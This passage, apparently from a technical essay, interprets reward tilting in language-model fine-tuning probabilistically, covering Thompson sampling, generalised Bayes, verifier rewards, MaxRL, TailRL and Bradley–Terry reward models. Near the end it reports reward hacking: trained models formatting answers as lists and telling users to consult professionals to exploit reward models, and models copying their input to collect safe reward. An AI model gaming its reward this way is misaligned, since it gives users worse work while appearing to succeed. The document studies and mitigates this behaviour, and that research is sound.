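Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore use the probability that the optimal plan reaches a given state and then takes a given action. At the first state, moving right has probability 0.5. The optimal plan reaches the second state only if the chain ends in +1, and then it moves right again. So "reach the second state and move right" has probability 0.5, and "reach the second state and leave" has probability 0. An agent that acts on these probabilities continues to the end once it has moved right, so it finds out the final reward after two attempts on average. Thompson sampling does equally well if the agent keeps its sampled world for the whole attempt. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average rate of visits to each state and action equals this probability.

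Computing the probability directly is intractable in most problems, so they approximate it with a method called VAPOR. Let λ(s,a) be the probability that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. VAPOR chooses the λ that maximises

Σ λ(s,a) · [E r(s,a) + σ(s,a) · √(−2 log λ(s,a))],

where E r is the expected reward under the agent's beliefs and σ measures how uncertain the agent is about that reward. The square root comes from a bound on how much the news that an action is optimal could raise its expected reward. The news is more surprising for an action that seemed unlikely to be optimal, so it can justify a larger revision: up to 1.2σ if the probability was 0.5, and 3.0σ if it was 0.01. Maximising the sum is a concave problem, which standard methods can solve. The resulting policy has a regret guarantee that matches the best known one for Thompson sampling under the same assumptions.

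VAPOR is still an approximation. On the chain, it always moves right, although the probability that moving right is optimal is only 0.5. Always moving right is the best way to explore there. In tests on 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks needed about half as much play to reach the peak score of an otherwise identical agent.

With a real probability of optimality, σ in the formula shrinks as the agent learns the rewards, so the bonus disappears and the policy settles on the best action. A tilted distribution with a fixed β stays spread out however much the agent learns, because β does not measure uncertainty.

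Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied this kind of probability to language models. They fine-tune a model to generate each candidate with roughly the probability that it has the highest reward, given the rewards measured so far. A separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, represents the beliefs about rewards, and the training objective has the same form as VAPOR's. In tests on improving answers to frequently asked questions, searching for heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits, their method needed fewer evaluations than the Bayesian, reinforcement-learning and evolutionary methods they compared it with.

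Unlike π_ref in the standard objective, the pretrained model here only gives the search a sensible starting point. The objective has no penalty for moving away from it, so the target does not depend on the pretrained model. If a protein is almost certainly the most stable, the target gives it nearly all the probability, however rarely the pretrained model would generate it. At every β, by contrast, the tilted distribution gives a response less probability the rarer it is under the reference model. This is reasonable if the aim is to preserve that model's behavior, but it would be strange in a probability of being best.

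### Updating beliefs without a likelihood

There is a way to defend the Bayesian claim without naming an event at all. Statisticians often want to learn about one feature of a population, such as its median, without building a model of how all the data arise. Without such a model there is no likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argue that beliefs can still be updated rationally, by the rule

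posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−loss(θ, x)),

where θ is the unknown feature, x is an observation and the loss measures how badly θ fits x. For a median, the loss is the distance |θ − x|. The result is often called a Gibbs posterior, and the approach generalised Bayesian inference. If θ is a response and the loss is −r/β, the rule produces the tilted distribution.

The main justification is coherence. If the losses from two observations add, beliefs should end up the same whether we process the observations together or one after the other. Not every rule satisfies this. If we multiplied by 1/(1 + loss), losses of 1 and 2 would give a factor of 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 in two steps, but 1/4 in one. Bissiri and colleagues add a few milder requirements: that a higher loss lowers the posterior probability, that a constant loss changes nothing, and that ruling out some values of θ before the update has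 the same effect as ruling them out afterwards. Only the exponential meets all these requirements.

They also derive the same rule by choosing the distribution that minimises the expected loss plus its KL divergence from the prior. This is the standard training objective with the sign reversed and β = 1. They prove that the penalty must be the KL divergence for the updates to be coherent. Generalised Bayes therefore gives a principled reason for both the exponential and the KL penalty, without requiring exp(r/β) to be the probability of anything. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) describes the definition of coherence as "restrictive" and lists other justifications for the rule, including PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how badly a learned predictor can perform on new data.

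Coherence does not determine the scale of the loss. Doubling every loss still satisfies all the requirements, but it squares each likelihood ratio. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a true likelihood, the scale is fixed and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayes. Otherwise the loss needs a weight w, which plays the role of 1/β and which someone has to choose. According to *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), the posterior keeps a probabilistic meaning only if this weight is calibrated against the prior.

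Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose w. One is to make the expected loss from a single observation equal to the expected loss from the prior. For a squared-error loss and a normal prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same weight as in a normal likelihood, where σ² is the variance of the data. Another is to make the posterior's intervals agree with conventional confidence intervals. A third is to ask an expert how much a particular imagined dataset would shift their odds.

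The choice can matter a great deal. Bissiri and colleagues grouped 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. Two settings of their calibration procedure gave w = 0.0036 and w = 0.0012, which they describe as "quite stable". But tripling w cubes every ratio, so ten-to-one evidence for one grouping over another at the lower weight becomes thousand-to-one evidence at the higher.

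Developers usually choose β based on how far they are willing to let the model drift, how much variety they want in its responses, or how long they think it can train before it starts exploiting the reward model's errors. These are sensible criteria, but none of them measures how much evidence a reward provides relative to the reference model, which w must express for the result to be a belief.

The larger difficulty is that generalised Bayes is a theory of beliefs about an unknown fact, such as a population's median, and more data bring the posterior closer to that fact. A language model produces its response, so no further data will reveal which response was the true one. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) puts a Gibbs posterior on generated inputs, but it does not claim a guarantee for them analogous to PAC-Bayes guarantees, which concern the estimation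 of a parameter.

Training twice on the same reward shows the difference. If the developer uses the tilted model as the new reference model and tilts it again with the same reward and the same β, the total factor is exp(2r/β), the same as tilting once with β halved. In the earlier example with β = 1, C's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.199 and then to 0.343. In statistics, counting the same evidence twice would be an error because it leads to overconfidence about a fact, but in fine-tuning the second tilt only applies the reward more strongly.

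Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, apply the rule to a case where there is an actual fact to learn. A bookmaker has set probabilities for six horses when it begins to rain. Ordinary Bayesian updating would require the probability of rain given that each horse wins, which is hard to estimate before the race. The bookmaker can more easily give each horse a loss that reflects how badly it runs on wet ground, and reweight the probabilities by exp(−λ · loss), where λ again sets the scale.

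Bissiri and Walker say that factor can be called the probability of the rain only if the information belongs to a known space of possible outcomes, and their axioms do not treat the factor as a probability. The bookmaker's revised odds can still be right or wrong, because one of the horses will win, but there is no such outcome against which to check the tilted distribution.

### An event that someone can check

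The remaining candidates are events that someone can observe and count, such as a program passing its tests or a reader finding a text inoffensive. Suppose 80 of every 100 readers would find a response inoffensive. If O = 1 means "a reader picked at random finds this inoffensive", its probability is 0.8, and anyone can check that figure by asking more readers. The reward must then be β · log 0.8, which is about −0.22 at β = 1.

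The rejection sampler can now use a reader's verdict instead of a coin flip. It draws a response from the reference model, shows it to a random reader, and keeps it if the reader finds it inoffensive. The kept responses follow the tilted distribution, but the verdict, unlike the coin flip, is evidence about the response, and the developer had to measure its likelihood. The developer also can no longer adjust β alone. Halving β without changing the reward would turn an acceptance probability of 0.8 into 0.64, while 80 per cent of readers would still find the response inoffensive.

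## Rewards that are real success probabilities

A verifier or judge that accepts or rejects each response supplies an event of the kind the Bayesian reading needs. Let p(accepted | x, y) be the chance that the verifier accepts response y to prompt x. If we draw a response from the reference model and learn only that the verifier accepted it, Bayes' rule gives

π_ref(y | x, accepted) = π_ref(y|x) · p(accepted | x, y) / p(accepted | x).

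This is the tilted distribution at β = 1 for the reward r = log p(accepted | x, y), as in Korbak and colleagues' example of non-offensive text. A developer can estimate Z(x), which here equals p(accepted | x), by sampling from the reference model and calculating the fraction of samples accepted.

### Exact verifiers and the usual coding

An exact verifier accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one, so the reward is log 1 = 0 for a correct response and log 0 = −∞ for a wrong one. Conditioning on correctness removes the wrong responses and multiplies the probabilities of the correct ones by the same factor. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this filtered distribution as the ideal target for training. Among all distributions that contain only correct responses, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence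 is −log Z(x), which is 4.6 if 1 per cent of the reference model's responses are correct.

Developers can't use this reward directly in the standard objective. A model that errs once in a million responses and one that errs half the time both have an expected reward of −∞, so the objective can't rank them. Developers usually give 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one instead. This changes the target, not just the units, because the gap between right and wrong is now finite. Tilting by a 0/1 reward multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). The table shows the effect when 1 per cent of the reference model's responses are correct.

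| β | Correct after tilting by a 0/1 reward | Correct after conditioning on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.99998% | 100% |

We can still read the 0/1 reward as a log-probability if we subtract 1 from it. Correct responses then have an acceptance probability of 1, and wrong ones have exp(−1/β). That would describe a verifier that accepts 37 per cent of wrong responses at β = 1 and about two in a billion at β = 0.05. The real verifier accepts none, so this error rate comes only from the choice of β.

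Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the 0/1 target approaches the filtered distribution as β goes to zero. They also argue that training is less likely to reach that distribution when β is small, because the reward dominates the gradient and the model tends to collapse onto a few correct solutions, as in Dymetman's small example. They therefore train towards the filtered distribution directly, using a family of divergences with a setting α that trades precision against variety. They measured variety by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. On theorem proving in Lean, a proof-checking language, low values of α gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods compared, and high values gave the highest pass@1.

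### Temperature as repeated verdicts

When the judge is noisy, p(accepted | x, y) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the numerical coding of verdicts matters again. If a developer records each verdict as 1 or 0, the expected reward of a response is its acceptance probability p. The standard objective then weights the response by exp(p/β), whereas conditioning on acceptance weights it by p. Suppose the judge accepts one response half the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Conditioning on acceptance multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 50, while the standard objective with 0/1 coding and β = 1 multiplies them by about 1.6.

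If the reward is log p, the tilting factor at temperature β is p^(1/β). When 1/β is a whole number, this is still the probability of a real event, that of 1/β independent verdicts all being favourable. In the example with readers, halving β from 1 to 1/2 reduced the acceptance probability from 0.8 to 0.64, which is the chance that two randomly chosen readers both find the text inoffensive.

Repeating the check makes no difference with an exact verifier, since 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power, but it matters a great deal with a noisy judge. If the judge accepts one response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the first is 1.5 times as likely to pass one verdict and about 58 times as likely to pass ten independent verdicts. At β = 2, each response is weighted by the square root of its acceptance probability p. This would correspond to half a verdict,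 so the weight can't be read as the probability of passing repeated verdicts.

The verdicts must also be independent once the response is fixed. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it combines different verifiers. It estimates how often each verifier accepts correct and incorrect responses, then multiplies the resulting likelihoods. Suppose every verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct responses and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by 4.5. If 1 per cent of responses are correct initially, correct responses make up 4 per cent of those accepted by one verifier, 48 per cent of those accepted by three and 99.997 per cent of those accepted by ten.

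Asking the same judge ten times may achieve much less. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers, had one language model judge each response repeatedly. The verdicts varied only on borderline responses and were otherwise unanimous, whether right or wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's responses are correct and another 2 per cent are wrong in a way that always fools the judge. Then at most a third of the responses that pass will be correct, however many favourable verdicts are required.

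A verifier's score can also express confidence about a fixed fact. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) reweight the model by V^α, where V estimates the probability that a chain of reasoning is correct and α corresponds to 1/β. They note that if V is calibrated, α = 1 gives exactly the model's distribution conditioned on correctness, and they call other values "tempered" versions. The repeated-verdict reading doesn't justify those versions. Raising V to the tenth power describes ten judges who err independently, whereas a proof with a 0.8 chance of being correct has that same chance however often anyone asks.

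Fadeeva and colleagues nevertheless test values of α up to 20. Their method proposes one reasoning step at a time and scores both the step's correctness and the prospects of what follows. It raises both scores to the power α and uses them to set the probability of keeping the step. After five rejections, it picks among the rejected candidates. A higher α makes acceptance stricter, and the share of steps that reached this fallback rose from about 46 per cent with α = 1 to as much as 71 per cent with α = 20.

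### Expected success or its logarithm

So far p has been the chance that a verifier accepts a given response. Now let p(x) be the model's success probability on prompt x. On a single prompt, any change that raises p(x) also raises log p(x). Across many prompts the two objectives differ, because all the prompts share one set of parameters.

One objective, the average of p(x), is the chance that the model solves a randomly chosen prompt. The other, the sum of log p(x), is the logarithm of the chance that it solves every prompt with one independent attempt at each. Suppose model A solves two prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and model B solves each with probability 0.4. Model A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4, but model B is more likely to solve both prompts, with a chance of 0.16 against 0.09.

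*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) argues for maximizing the logarithm of the success probability p. Its method, MaxRL, starts from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises an objective fastest. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a prompt with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 100 and one with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 2, whereas maximizing expected success weights both equally.

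The weight of 100 is less extreme than it looks, because the gradient of p is small when success is rare. Suppose training adjusts a single number for each prompt, the log-odds of success. The gradient of p is then p(1−p), which is 0.0099 for the hard prompt and 0.25 for the medium one. Training on expected success therefore gives the hard prompt about 1/25 as much influence as the medium one. Dividing by p changes the gradients to 0.99 and 0.5, which gives the hard prompt about twice as much influence. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers this weighting and another that cancels p(1−p), so that every prompt has equal influence. The second amounts to training on the log-odds of success.

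Tajwar and colleagues relate the logarithm to repeated attempts. Since pass@k equals 1 − (1−p)^k, the standard series for the logarithm gives

log p = −Σ_k (1−p)^k / k

∇ log p = Σ_k (1/k) · ∇ pass@k,

where ∇ stands for the gradient and k runs over all positive whole numbers. Expected success uses only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where a model may need many attempts to succeed once. Stopping the series after T terms gives a weight of (1 − (1−p)^T)/p, which rises from 1 towards 1/p as T grows.

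MaxRL estimates the gradient by sampling N responses and averaging ∇ log π(y|x) over the K correct ones. REINFORCE, the classic method for maximizing expected reward, sums the same terms but divides by N instead of K. If only one of 16 responses is correct, REINFORCE gives it a weight of 1/16 and MaxRL gives it a weight of 1.

Dividing by K works because the correct samples are draws from the model in training, conditioned on success, and the average of ∇ log π over that distribution is exactly ∇ log p. The estimate is zero when every sample fails, so its expected value is ∇ log p times the chance of at least one success. This expected value is the gradient of the series cut off at T = N. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract a baseline and skip prompts with no successes, which lowers the cut-off to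 N − 1.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that this approximately maximises arcsin(√p), where p is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly, and that fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers approximately maximises log p. The two methods weight prompts quite differently when p is near 0 or 1.

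| Objective | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | (1 − (1−p)^16)/p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

### What happened in training

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the exact log-likelihood can be computed for comparison. An untrained network picks the correct class from ImageNet's thousand about 0.1 per cent of the time. REINFORCE made almost no progress from that starting point, but MaxRL performed nearly as well as ordinary supervised training when it had 1,024 or more samples per image.

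They then trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve mazes. With 128 samples per maze, MaxRL solved 84.4 per cent of test mazes on one attempt and 94.3 per cent within 256 attempts, while GRPO solved 39.6 and 43.0 per cent. In a separate test, MaxRL with four samples per maze beat RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, with 128 samples.

A language model with 360 million parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes through the same data. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook both at around 30 passes. Its final advantage was modest at pass@1 and very large at pass@1024.

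| Method on GSM8K | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 27.5 | 38.8 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| PKPO, trained for pass@16 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and improved pass@k over GRPO and the untrained base model in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to find a correct answer with a perfect verifier. On the harder BeyondAIME benchmark, majority voting with the larger model got 14 per cent of answers right after MaxRL training, against 7 per cent for both GRPO and the base model.

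These results are strong evidence that log p is a good training signal, at least for small models, but weaker evidence that it is the right measure of success. MaxRL beat RLOO at pass@1 and PKPO at pass@16, the metrics those two methods were set to maximise. Their weakness is therefore probably in how they train, and the natural explanation is that they learn too little from hard prompts.

The language-model runs also had no KL penalty, so they had no fixed prior to update. The only probability in them is the current model's success probability.

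### Is the logarithm the best choice?

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) disputes the idea that training should get as close to maximum likelihood as possible. It replaces the weight 1/p with p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected success, γ = 1 gives log-likelihood, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. It also derives an unbiased estimator for every γ, again cutting off the series according to the number of samples. When one response in 16 is correct, the estimator multiplies the average over correct samples by 1/16 at γ = 0, by 1 at γ = 1 and by 8.5 at γ = 2. When γ is large, a single lucky sample can therefore dominate an update, making the updates noisier.

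To compare values of γ fairly, Zheng fixes the length of the update and asks which direction most improves the metric that developers care about. The answer depends on the metric, how easily each prompt's success probability moves, and the noise. If the metric is pass@1 and noise is ignored, the best small step has γ = 0, because it follows the gradient of average success, which is by definition the direction that raises it fastest. MaxRL's better pass@1 after thousands of steps is consistent with this, because a step that gains less now can make rare successes common enough to learn from later. Zheng's argument is theoretical and uses stylised examples rather than trained models, so it shows that γ = 1 need not be best, but not which value is.

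MaxRL also requires a yes-or-no reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold τ as a separate test. The expected reward is the area under the curve of P(r > τ), the probability of exceeding each threshold. Their method, TailRL, maximises the area under its logarithm instead:

J = ∫ log P(r > τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

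J can be interpreted through the probability of passing an audit with evenly spaced reward thresholds. The model produces a fresh response for each threshold and passes only if every response's reward exceeds its threshold. J is the logarithm of the probability of passing, divided by the number of thresholds, as that number goes to infinity. With a 0/1 reward, every threshold is the same test, so J reduces to log p, where p is the probability that a response gets a reward of 1.

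Suppose one model scores 0.5 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, while another scores 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected reward of 0.55. In an audit with thresholds at 0 and 0.5, the first passes with probability 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the second passes with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. TailRL ranks the second model higher, even though it fails outright 45 per cent of the time. The audit is a real event, but someone has to choose which audit to run. The ranking also depends on the reward's scale, because stretching part of the scale gives that part more thresholds.

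Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up C++ programs. Incorrect programs earned a reward of zero, and correct ones earned a reward equal to their speed-up factor. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which is safe and earns a reward of 1, and more than 98 per cent of their programs were correct. TailRL's programs were correct less often, but their average reward during training reached 2.92. On test problems, the best of 1,024 TailRL programs was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input, while the best from GRPO and RLOO were no faster than the input.

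When the task was to click the right element on a screen, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1. But TailRL matched RLOO's success rate over 1,024 attempts with 8 attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 on a 7-billion-parameter one. The advantage was smaller where success was already common. On mazes, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO all learned well from starting models that often found the shortest path, but GRPO and RLOO did not improve reliably from the weakest starting models.

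### When to maximise expected success

Expected success is the right measure when each user gets one answer, every prompt matters equally and nothing filters out failures. In that case, a model that solves one kind of question with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 serves its users better than one that solves both with probability 0.4. Pass@k matters more when a program can test many attempts and keep one that works, as in theorem proving.

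The two aims can conflict within one model. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes the conflict to shared parameters. Improving performance on some prompts can reduce it on others, and methods that target pass@k can put extra weight on the prompts that cause this. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models training as shifting probability among strategies shared by all prompts. It proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain prompts, any gain in pass@1 must lower success on some prompt. If the hardest prompts depend on strategies that do poorly on average, the base model must also overtake the trained one at large k. Liu shows that the conflict can disappear when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt. MaxRL's improvements over its base models suggest that strategies overlap more in practice than the proof assumes,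 or that the base model would overtake only at a larger k than was tested.

Log-likelihood is also more sensitive to bad prompts. A single impossible prompt has log p = −∞, which makes the average −∞ for every model. Cutting off the series avoids this, but doesn't fix prompts with a wrong answer key. A good model rarely gives the listed wrong answer, so when it does, MaxRL counts the mistake as a rare success and gives it extra weight.

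Random errors by the verifier cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the verifier reverses each verdict with probability ε, independently of everything else. The chance of acceptance becomes ε + (1−2ε)p. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows that the gradient of expected success is then multiplied by 1−2ε and keeps its direction. With ε = 0.1, the gradient on every prompt is 80 per cent of its original size. Under log-likelihood, the weight on a prompt with p = 0.01 falls from 100 to 7.4, and only one in twelve of the accepted responses that MaxRL averages over is correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also studies random reversals and redraws them each time a prompt comes up, so its controlled tests leave out persistent blind spots, which can change the direction of the gradient under either objective.

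## Preference scores are log-odds between pairs

A verifier judges each response separately, so a response can have its own probability of success. When annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, their choices instead reflect the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The standard model of these choices gives each response a score, but only the difference between two scores is a log-odds. Reading a single preference reward as the probability of an event therefore requires an extra definition.

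### The Bradley–Terry model

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, and chess ratings rest on the same idea. Each response has a positive strength s, and

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A response with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons in four. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network's output, so Lambert follows the usual practice of writing s = exp(r), where r can be any number. Then

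P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability. So exp(r) is a relative strength, and r_A − r_B is the log-odds that A beats B. Engineers fit the scores by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded comparisons.

The arbitrary constant for each prompt, C(x), cancels in these differences and in the tilted distribution. It matters when someone applies a nonlinear function to the scores.

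The model requires odds to multiply, which is a strong assumption about the data. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C six to one. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this assumes an annotator who perceives each response's true quality with some random error, and that the size of the error is the same for every response. Sun doubts that the size is constant, because preference data mix easy and hard questions, which is like using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Sun's more general formula divides the quality gap by the size of the error. A gap of 2 gives an 88 per cent preference when the error has size 1, but only 66 per cent when it has size 3. A small score difference can therefore mean either that two responses are nearly equal in quality or that annotators could hardly tell them apart.

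Sun also points out that chess has far fewer players than games, while a preference dataset has about as many responses as comparisons, so the reward model has to infer most scores from similar texts. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still calls this the canonical reward model and says the formula is an approximation that often works well.

### Which of two responses is the good one

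The Bradley–Terry formula is also a Bayesian posterior. Suppose that every response is either good or bad, that A and B are good independently of each other, and that r is the log-odds of being good. Up to a common factor, the four possibilities have these weights:

- both are good: exp(r_A) · exp(r_B)
- only A is good: exp(r_A)
- only B is good: exp(r_B)
- neither is good: 1

If we learn that exactly one of A and B is good, we can rule out the first and last possibilities. The probability that A is the good one is then exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

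For example, if A is good with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5, their odds are 9 and 1, and the posterior for A is 0.9. Odds of 0.09 and 0.01 give the same posterior, but then A is good with probability 0.08 and B with probability 0.01. The missing constant C(x) therefore contains the information about whether responses to this prompt are any good.

This reading holds only if annotators choose A with the posterior probability and see only pairs with exactly one good response. The second condition is unrealistic. If annotators also see pairs in which both or neither are good, and pick at random between them, they choose A with probability ½ + ½(g_A − g_B), where g_A and g_B are the probabilities that A and B are good. In the example, this is 0.70 rather than 0.90, so a Bradley–Terry fit would give a score gap of 0.85, while the true difference in log-odds is 2.20. Letting annotators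 set such pairs aside would restore the formula. Recording whether both responses were good or both were bad would be better still, because those labels do carry information about C(x).

### Tilting by the raw score

Developers usually use r itself as the reward, so the log-odds between two responses are divided by β in the tilted distribution. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60 to 40, a score gap of 0.41. At β = 1, tilting multiplies A's odds against B by 1.5. If the reference model was equally likely to produce either, the tilted model produces A rather than B 60 per cent of the time, matching the annotators. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or 58, and the model produces A 98 per cent of the time. As with repeated verdicts, 58 to 1 is also the odds that ten independent annotators all prefer A, given that they all agree.

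Whether this is sensible depends on why the split was 60 to 40, and the score is the same whatever the reason. If A is slightly better for everyone and annotators often misjudge, it is right to choose A nearly always. But if 40 per cent of people have good reasons to want B, training has almost removed the response they want.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so ordinary classifiers can replace the Bradley–Terry loss. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but not for the standard objective, because the tilted distribution depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Two scores that rank responses identically can therefore produce very different models.

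### "Good" means better than a reference answer

Wang and colleagues ask which transformation of the score is the right one. They start from the aim of sampling responses conditional on an event G, that the response is good. As with a verifier's verdict, the reward then has to be log p(G | x, y). It remains to say what G is. Applying the sigmoid directly to r would be a mistake, since r contains the arbitrary C(x). Wang and colleagues' solution is to choose a reference answer for each prompt and call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to that answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score, so the reward becomes

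u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)).

C(x) cancels in the difference. Someone can also check the event by showing annotators the response beside the reference answer and counting how often they prefer the response.

The transformation matters most for responses that are already good. In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the reference answer with probability 0.99 and a second beats it with probability 0.999. At β = 1, tilting by the raw score multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while tilting by the transformed score multiplies them by about 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably cannot measure it reliably. At β = 0.1, the raw factor grows to about 11 billion and the transformed factor to about 1.09.

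The new reward rises one for one with r far below the reference answer and flattens out towards zero above it. The raw score also has a probabilistic reading. If the reference answer is so good that every response nearly always loses to it, log σ(r − r_ref) is almost exactly r − r_ref, so the transformation only shifts the reward by a constant and has almost no effect. Tilting by the raw score at β = 1 therefore amounts to conditioning on beating an answer that almost always wins. Annotators would almost never observe that event, so its probability is an extrapolation from the model.

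### Several qualities at once

The same definition tells developers how to combine rewards. If the goal is a response that is good in every respect, the reward should be the log-probability that it beats a reference answer on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and on any other quality that counts. When the judgements are independent, the probabilities multiply and the transformed scores add:

u(x,y) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i,ref(x)).

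The sum then works as a logical AND. The earlier example compared a response with a 0.9 chance on each quality to one with chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding raw scores favoured neither, but adding transformed scores at β = 1 favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

Once the prompt and response are fixed, only the judgement is random, so independence here is a claim about judges. Suppose half of all readers find a blunt answer helpful and half find it harmless. The probability that a reader finds it both is 0.5 if the two halves are the same readers and 0 if they do not overlap, but the formula gives 0.25 in either case. Separate reward models cannot show how much the two groups overlap because each one describes a single quality, and Wang and colleagues say the problem is impossible to solve without an extra assumption.

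### How well the transformation works

Wang and colleagues tested it on a small PaLM 2 model from Google, using Anthropic's datasets of human comparisons, with about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, r_ref was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, based on 64 samples. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model not used in training and a larger PaLM 2 model.

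Models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than models trained on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, according to both judges. The transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts. Models trained on the raw reward had learned to format answers as lists, which the helpfulness model scored highly, and to tell users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, which the harmlessness model scored highly.

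Neither half of the transformation helped on its own. Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because r_ref depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref did worse than using the raw score, because a raw score of zero has no fixed meaning.

A response met the combined goal if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. It also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 samples. Picking from samples leaves little room for exploiting the reward model's errors, so the gain there probably comes from the transformed sum acting as a logical AND of the two qualities. The larger reward model that judged this comparison learned from the same human data as the smaller ones, so it may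 share some of their mistakes.

These experiments support the shape of the reward more than its literal interpretation. Wang and colleagues used penalty weights (β) from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the transformed helpfulness reward. Since tilting raises the probability to the power 1/β, the target was a response that beats the reference answer in every one of about 7 to 49 independent comparisons, a much stricter condition than beating it once.

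A later test was less favourable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with several versions of the reward. They measured how often each trained model beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for response length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
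| log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented training from collapsing but did not improve the model over its starting point. In this setting, it did not stop reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls. The plain sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues propose, did best.

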